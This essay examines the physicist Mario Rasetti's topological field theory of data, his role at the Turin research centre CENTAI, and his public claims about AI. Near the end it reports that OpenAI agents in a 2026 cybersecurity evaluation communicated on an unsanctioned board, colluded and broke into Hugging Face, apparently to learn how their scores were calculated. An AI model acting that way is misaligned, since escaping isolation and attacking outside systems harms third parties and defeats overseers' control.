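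A field theory also needs an action, the expression that determines how the field behaves. Rasetti and Merelli build theirs from the combinatorial Laplacian,

$$\Delta_d=\partial_{d+1}\partial_{d+1}^{*}+\partial_d^{*}\partial_d$$

where $\partial_d$ is the boundary operation in dimension $d$ and the star marks its transpose. The Laplacian governs how heat would spread over the complex, through the operator $e^{-t\Delta_d}$, the heat kernel. Unevenness dies away with time, and whatever the holes protect remains. For the four edges of the square at $\eta=1$, the Laplacian has the eigenvalues 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the heat kernel is

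$$1+2e^{-2t}+e^{-4t}$$

As $t$ grows, the trace tends to 1, the number of loops. Once the diagonals and triangles are added, there are six edges and all six eigenvalues are 4, so the trace becomes $6e^{-4t}$ and tends to 0. Rasetti and Merelli write that the trace is proportional to the Poincaré series $P(z)=b_0+b_1z+b_2z^2+\dots$, whose coefficients are the Betti numbers. In this example, the trace gives the right count only at large $t$.

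Rasetti and Merelli next build the gauge group from two parts. The first is the mapping class group, which contains the ways of transforming a space into itself without tearing it. Two ways count as the same if one can deform continuously into the other. A plain loop has only two. Any rotation can slide back to where it started, so it counts as doing nothing, but a reflection reverses the direction of travel, and no sliding can undo that. The second part describes what can be done to the data and in what order. In hospital records, for instance, a discharge can follow an admission but not come before it. They draw such rules as arrows between states and turn the possible paths into an algebra.

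They then use the group to define a language. Its letters are the basic transformations, and its words are sequences of those letters. An automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them, reads a word letter by letter and determines whether it belongs to the language. The plain loop needs only one letter, for the reflection. Two reflections cancel, so a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can sort every word. A large data set would need a far bigger automaton. They hoped analysts could use it to query the data for structures that nobody had thought to look for. The patterns would appear as correlations in the field, meaning how strongly its value in one place is related to its value in another.

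### How much of the theory works?

Persistent homology works and had been developed by others, while the field theory was a proposal. Rasetti and Merelli wrote the 2015 paper "with no formulas", apart from a few symbols, and did not apply the method to any data set in it. The 2016 chapter contains more mathematics, but much of it defines known objects such as the boundary operator and the Laplacian. In it, they call the work a long-term programme. They concede that several details remain to be worked out and that parts of the language problem may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could solve every case.

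The order of the steps is also a problem. Several different field theories can fit the same complex. To choose among them, Rasetti and Merelli compare each theory's Betti numbers with those from ordinary persistent homology and keep the one that matches. They therefore have to compute the Betti numbers before they can use the field theory, so recovering them from it adds nothing new. The theory's value would have to come from the correlations and the language, and the 2015 paper has no numerical example of either.

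Rasetti and Merelli say applications had "started to confirm" the theory's reach, and single out a model of the immune system and an analysis of brain scans of people in a psychedelic state. For the brain scans they cite, among others, Giovanni Petri and colleagues, who used persistent homology. That work supports the use of topology on real data but does not test the gauge group or the language.

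They also offered the programme as a possible alternative to machine learning. They argued that machine learning starts from properties of the data that someone already knows, and that no set of training examples can cover every possible behaviour, whereas topology lets the structure emerge without prior assumptions. That claim about topology is too strong, because topology also requires prior choices, starting with which data points count as close to each other. Unsupervised learning, which they mention, also looks for structure in data without labels.

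Most of the people who have visibly taken up the theory are close to the authors. *Topological characterization of S[B] systems* (2015) lists two of Rasetti's papers with Merelli among its references. *Topological Interpretation of Interactive Computation* (2019), which Merelli co-wrote, uses the field theory of data to describe a computer that keeps interacting with its surroundings. Holes in the space stand for missing relations between inputs and outputs, and a computation has to find a path around them. *Quantum Adiabatic Evolution for Global Optimization in Big Data* (2018), by Imtiyaz, a master's student in Islamabad, suggests the theory as a remedy for the fragility of qubits, but Imtiyaz thanks Rasetti for guiding him throughout. Published criticism is also scarce, most likely because few outsiders tried to use the theory, since it came without a procedure they could run and compare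 with other methods.

### CENTAI

CENTAI was a more practical venture. The bank Intesa Sanpaolo and a team of scientists founded it in March 2022, and the bank announced it on 14 June. According to Intesa Sanpaolo's *Introducing CENTAI, Advanced Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence Based in Turin* (2022), it was a joint-stock company with about fifty researchers. The bank owned 49% and the scientific members controlled 51%. Three of the seven directors represented the bank. The other four were Marco Ciurcina, who chaired the board; the theologian Paolo Benanti; Filippo Raiteri; and Francesco Bonchi, a co-founder and the research director.

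Rasetti chaired the scientific committee but did not sit on the board. He told the bank's press office that CENTAI would aim "beyond machine learning", meaning research into the foundations of AI and into causality, drawing on the theory of natural language, cognitive science and neuroscience. Part of this continues his work with Merelli, since the 2016 chapter had taken Judea Pearl's causal diagrams as a model. He did not mention topology or field theory.

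The company's declared mission was to help "the governing class" make rational decisions. Its more immediate task was to develop methods of data analysis for Intesa Sanpaolo, particularly for its new digital bank, Isybank, and for outside firms. Capponi (2023) reported in *Intesa Sp crea a Torino il suo hub per l'IA* that, at CENTAI's public presentation in Turin on 28 February 2023, Bonchi insisted it was a research institute and not a consultancy. Bonchi also described work on synthetic data, artificial records with all the characteristics of real ones. A bank can use these to test software without handing over its customers' accounts, but records that copy the originals too closely can reveal the identities of real people. Benanti chaired a separate ethics committee.

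CENTAI's best-documented project concerns financial crime. It belongs to the AFC Digital Hub, a consortium with Intesa Sanpaolo, the bank's innovation centre, the University of Turin and the Politecnico. Money launderers often pass funds quickly through several accounts to hide where they came from. Each transfer may look harmless, and the scheme is visible only in the pattern of transfers. Finding such patterns is a typical problem for people trained in complex systems. In September 2023 the consortium reported that its first year's models raised fewer false alarms and caught some of these chains. Intesa Sanpaolo's *Turin Hosts First International Special Day on AI for Financial Crime Fight* (2023) gives no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The hub was still active in November 2025, when Silvia Ronchiadin spoke on its behalf at a conference in Turin, according to Università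 di Torino's programme (2025).

Rasetti is the clearest link between CENTAI and ISI. His presidency of ISI ended around the time he took up the post at CENTAI, and the two may have overlapped. Intesa Sanpaolo did not mention ISI in either announcement, and nothing suggests that ISI had a stake in CENTAI.

Politecnico di Torino's *Alumni Convention* (2023) names him as president of CENTAI's scientific committee on 22 November 2023, the last firm date for the role. He turned 85 in July 2026 and may well still hold the post, but that needs confirmation from CENTAI.

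Turin also has a national AI institute, AI4I, which is easy to confuse with CENTAI. In early 2023 the government had chosen the city for such an institute but had not yet set it up. AI4I's *The Institute* names Fabio Pammolli, an economist at the Politecnico di Milano, as its president. AI4I's *Officine d'Intelligenza* (2026), the agenda for a February 2026 forum, lists Marco Pavone as chair of the institute's scientific committee. There is no evidence that Rasetti has a role at AI4I.

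## What does Rasetti say about AI, and how well do his claims hold up?

Since 2019, Rasetti has told general audiences, with little variation, that AI is a formidable tool that will enlarge what people can do but will never replace them. He argued this in his *Asimmetrie* essay of October 2019. *IA, grandi attrezzi da controllare* (Secchi, 2025) and *L'AI è già tra di noi* (Rigamonti, 2026) report his later talks on the subject at the Stati Generali dell'Intelligenza Artificiale, a yearly conference in Milan. He gives his reasons most fully in an interview with Edoardo Lisi in Startmag's *L'era delle macchine pensanti* (2025) and in *AI: lavori in corso* (2026), a February paper for Luiss University in Rome. All of these predate the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, which bear directly on one of his main claims.

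### Correlation and cause

Rasetti told Lisi that 80% of human knowledge is causal, and that AI finds correlations but can't tell whether one event causes another. He gave no source for the percentage. The claim about causes has a solid mathematical basis. Suppose a data set records only whether the wind blows ($x$) and whether a windmill turns ($y$). One can write the probability of any combination in two ways:

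$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

The middle expression describes a world in which wind turns mills, and the one on the right describes a world in which mills make wind. Both fit the records perfectly. Finding out which is true requires stopping the mill by hand and seeing whether the wind drops.

People face the same limit, and they get past it by experimenting or being told the answer. Language models learn from text that contains many such answers. Kıcıman and colleagues, in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), gave models the names of two quantities and asked which one influences the other. The best result was 97% correct, although the models may have seen the test pairs in training. Dettki and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), tested models on problems where two causes can produce the same effect. GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro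 and Claude often came closer to the correct probabilities than the human participants did, but missed some of the subtler patterns. AI agents can also experiment. An agent looking for a software fault can change one line, rerun the program and check whether the error has gone.

In February 2026 Rasetti qualified his claim, writing that machines learn almost nothing about causation unless their training examples include explicit statements of what causes what. Ordinary writing is full of such statements, so the exception largely applies to language models. His point still holds for programs that learn only from measurements.

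### Brains and Turing machines

Rasetti also makes the bolder claim that the brain does things no Turing machine can. In 2019 he wrote that neuroscience had run into problems that are undecidable in Turing's sense, and that the brain solves them. In 2025 he told Lisi that many neuroscientists now believe the brain performs operations that no such machine can perform.

Alan Turing described his imaginary machine in 1936. As *Non-Computability of Consciousness* (2007) explains, the machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and an internal state. The state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and what the next state is. For example, to add one to a binary number, the head starts at the right-hand end, changes each 1 to 0 and moves left, then changes the first 0 or blank to 1 and stops. This turns 1011 into 1100. A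 machine of this kind can execute any algorithm. Rasetti told Lisi that Turing machines compute only a small subset of the computable functions, the "recursive" ones, but in standard usage the recursive functions are all the computable ones. He is right that quantum computers are limited to the same functions. They may be faster, but a Turing machine could eventually compute anything they can.

Some problems do lie beyond every Turing machine. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on its own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. A brain would have to settle every case to beat this limit, because a machine can store the answers to any finite number of cases. Nothing suggests that people can do this. A program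 that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem never stops, and mathematicians needed about 350 years to prove that.

Rasetti's claim that machine learning can itself lead to undecidable questions is better supported. Ben-David and colleagues proved in *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019) that the usual axioms of mathematics can't settle whether a certain learning problem is solvable. But their problem involves infinite sets, and real data sets are finite.

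The physicist Roger Penrose has made the best-known argument that no computer can match the brain. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of mechanical rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so they can't be following those rules. But the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and nobody could check this for rules as complicated as a brain's. *Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience* (2024) instead defines consciousness as awareness of mental states, and therefore as something other than an algorithm. Its inference that no machine can run consciousness comes close to assuming the conclusion.

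Rasetti also appeals to Φ, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's measure of consciousness, and says that calculating it would take a computer that goes beyond Turing's rules. *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) describes Φ as a system's capacity to integrate information, found by comparing different ways of cutting the system in two. A network of $n$ parts can be cut in $2^{n-1}-1$ ways: 7 for four parts, and about $6\times10^{29}$ for a hundred. Comparing them all is hopeless in practice for a brain, but a Turing machine could in principle calculate Φ for any finite network whose workings are fully known. Φ is therefore computable, though extremely slow to compute.

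*Is Consciousness Computable?* (2014) makes a stronger version of the claim, that no computer can model a mind that integrates its information completely. But the paper then treats the brain as an ordinary physical system that seems unified because other people can't take it apart. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) further objects that replacing a person's neurons with digital parts that do the same job could lower Φ without changing anything the person says. So even if Φ were uncomputable, that would not limit what a machine can say or do.

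Rasetti places much of the physical basis of consciousness in the amygdala, a brain structure important for fear, and says artificial networks imitate only the cortex. However, people in whom disease has destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain remain conscious and can have normal intelligence, though they feel little fear. Today's machines may well lack consciousness, but Rasetti's arguments don't show that they do.

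### Noise and ergodicity

Lisi asked about abilities that appear suddenly in large models, and Rasetti answered with statistical mechanics, his own field. A system is ergodic if a single copy of it, given enough time, passes through all its possible states in the right proportions. Rasetti uses the simplest version, in which every state is equally likely. Citing the linguist Noam Chomsky, he said that language can't be ergodic. This is easy to accept, since an Italian novel, however long, will never show how often English words occur. But if the method behind language models assumes ergodicity, their success needs explaining. Rasetti said that ergodicity needs a great deal of noise, and that a model's billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, supply enough.

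The link to physics is real. At each step a model gives every candidate for the next word a score $s_i$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

This is the formula for a magnet, with the score in place of the energy and the sign reversed. As with the magnet, a low $T$ favours the leading candidate and a high $T$ makes the probabilities more equal. But here the formula only ensures that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The model doesn't have to pass through every possible sentence. In training, a program runs the model on real text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that comes next. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it, and this holds whether or not language is ergodic.

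The parameters don't produce noise either. They stay fixed after training, and the same text leads to the same probabilities. Chance enters when the program draws the next word, and setting the temperature $T$ close to zero nearly removes it without making the model less fluent. Training does involve noise, which can help the parameters settle on good values, but this noise comes from processing the text in random batches. Having more parameters helps mainly because it lets the model capture more patterns. The model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each word, so Rasetti is right that large models use a lot of energy, though not for the reason he gives.

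He also told Lisi that ChatGPT goes through the dictionary counting how often each word appears next to every other, or one or two words away. Older programs worked roughly like this, but with 50,000 words there are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible five-word sequences, so almost all of them have a count of zero. Current models instead learn which earlier words matter for predicting the next one, even when those words are pages back.

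### Originality

Rasetti argues that machines will never surpass people in the highest functions of the mind, because language models choose what is probable, whereas genius promotes the improbable and breaks paradigms. But probability depends on what a system has learned. An idea can be very rare in human writing and still be the most likely next step for a model trained to find proofs. Developers also reward models for answers that pass a check, however unusual those answers are. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo won a game of Go with the help of a move that it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000.

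The mathematics of autumn 2026 is a much harder test of Rasetti's claims. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns how close a fast program can get to the best solution of a problem. One example is Max Cut, where the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known fast method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to do it would also give fast solutions to a huge family of other difficult problems.

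Proofs in this area usually write each possible answer in a code, so that a checker who reads only a few symbols can catch a false answer. The standard "long code" lists the result of every possible yes-or-no question about an answer. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years. She wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike the codes specialists already used. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and she suspected that a more natural proof might exist. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI's success.

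Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in November Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture about the permanent, a relative of the determinant. For a two-by-two table of numbers, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. The determinant of a large table is easy to compute, but Valiant conjectured that no short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an $n\times n$ table takes at least $e^{\Omega(\log^{4/3} n)}$ operations, while OpenAI's shows that it takes at least $e^{\Omega(\log^{5/4}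 n)}$. Both bounds grow faster than any power of $n$.

People posed all these problems, so Rasetti could reply that changing a paradigm means asking a new question, and that the proofs only answer old ones. But his claim to Lisi was about creative originality in general, and a new construction that solves a problem experts had worked on for 24 years is original in any ordinary sense.

### Truth, proof and control

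Rasetti calls truth the most fragile of AI's open problems. He told Lisi that only people who witness an event have the truth about it, and that everyone else has representations of it. He hopes that mathematics can help to expose manipulation, because nobody can prove a false statement. That is true of theorems, but a mathematical proof can't establish whether a politician took a bribe.

In February 2026 he applied the same idea to safety. An AI that improves itself has to use its own reasoning to judge that reasoning. Rasetti compares this to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of rules that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency, and concludes that any guarantee of safety must come from outside. His point about guarantees is fair, but an AI can still improve itself without proving anything, by testing a new version and keeping it if it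 performs better.

Rasetti then uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. He infers that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI will find it. This doesn't follow, because the missing proof shows only that the property fails in some mathematical structure that obeys the axioms, and that structure need not be the real machine. He ends by saying, correctly, that no AI can do what is provably impossible. But a proof applies only to the system it describes, and engineers can describe a system wrongly.

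Rasetti was more relaxed in 2019, when he saw no sign that people would struggle to restrain a misbehaving AI and thought that robots with ambitions for power were a very long way off. By July 2026 there was a clear sign, because OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents didn't need ambitions for power to get out of control, and seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores. Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that sceptics used to say the time to panic would be when agents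 escaped and conspired to hack websites.

Rasetti ended the 2019 essay by saying that people should worry about people, not machines, and he repeated this in 2026. The break-in gives his claim some support, since people designed the evaluation and its safeguards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned at the Milan conference in May 2026, two months before the break-in, that people could lose control of AI systems, sometimes without noticing.

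### Who owns the knowledge?

At that conference Rasetti sounded less cheerful than in 2019. According to Rigamonti, he regretted that scientists had lacked the strength to set limits on the harm their research might do, and he gave AI as his example. He also objected that private companies now own knowledge as well as the data that AI relies on.

Some of this was already in the 2019 essay, where Rasetti noted that much of the data scientists use belongs to large companies and warned of digital manipulation and severe ethical constraints to come. But he also expected digital technology to take knowledge out of the hands of a few and spread it more widely than Gutenberg's printing had, the opposite of what he was describing by 2026.

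His own position at CENTAI raises the same issue, since a bank owned 49% of the company at its launch. He came closest to addressing the bank's role at the presentation in February 2023, when, according to Capponi, he spoke of an unprecedented "embrace" between banking and science. He expected it to turn the bank into an ecosystem of services that would make life fairer, calmer and richer. He welcomed the arrangement but didn't explain who should own the results. He could point out that the scientists held the majority, and that one bank's share in a small laboratory is hardly comparable to the power of the largest technology companies.

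Rasetti's remedy is for Europe to invest more. He told Lisi that the European Union can't be a good referee if it has never kicked a ball. He put the past year's investment in AI at €6 billion in Europe and $2.7 trillion in the United States, and in May 2026 he raised the American figure to about $3 trillion. Marco Dell'Aguzzo, writing in the same issue of the magazine as Lisi's interview, puts the largest American technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at almost $400 billion. Europe is far behind on either figure, but Rasetti's figure for the United States looks several times too large.

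### Forecasts and figures

His numbers are often unreliable. In 2019 he predicted that the time needed to double all the data ever produced would fall from about a year to 12 hours by 2025. The prediction closely resembles one in a 2013 article on the website Industry Tap, which credited its forecast to IBM. Doubling every 12 hours for one month would multiply the total by $2^{60}$, or about a billion billion. No statistical office measures the world's data, but Rasetti's own figures refute the forecast. He put the output for 2018 at about Avogadro's number of bytes ($6\times10^{23}$) and the output for 2025 at $7.5\times10^{23}$, an increase of only a quarter in seven years. Yet in the paper containing the 2025 figure, he wrote that the doubling time was approaching less than 24 hours.

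He also cited an estimate that half of all jobs would disappear within a decade, by October 2029. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). A low rate doesn't rule out the forecast, because new jobs can make up for lost ones, but no job losses on that scale have shown up with less than three years to go.

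Secchi quotes Rasetti as saying in May 2025 that Google's data centres use 40% of Ireland's electricity. Ireland's Central Statistics Office puts the share for all data centres in the country at 22% in 2024. In the same May 2025 talk, Rasetti said that digital technology uses about 4% of the world's electricity. By February 2026 he was saying that AI alone uses more than 4%, which would be roughly 1,200 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year.

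In May 2026 Rasetti put the electricity use of AI and data centres at more than 1,000 TWh over twelve months. His figure may come from the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2024*, which suggested that data centres, AI and cryptocurrency together could reach that level in 2026. But the agency's later report, *Energy and AI* (2025), estimates that all data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projects about 945 TWh for 2030.
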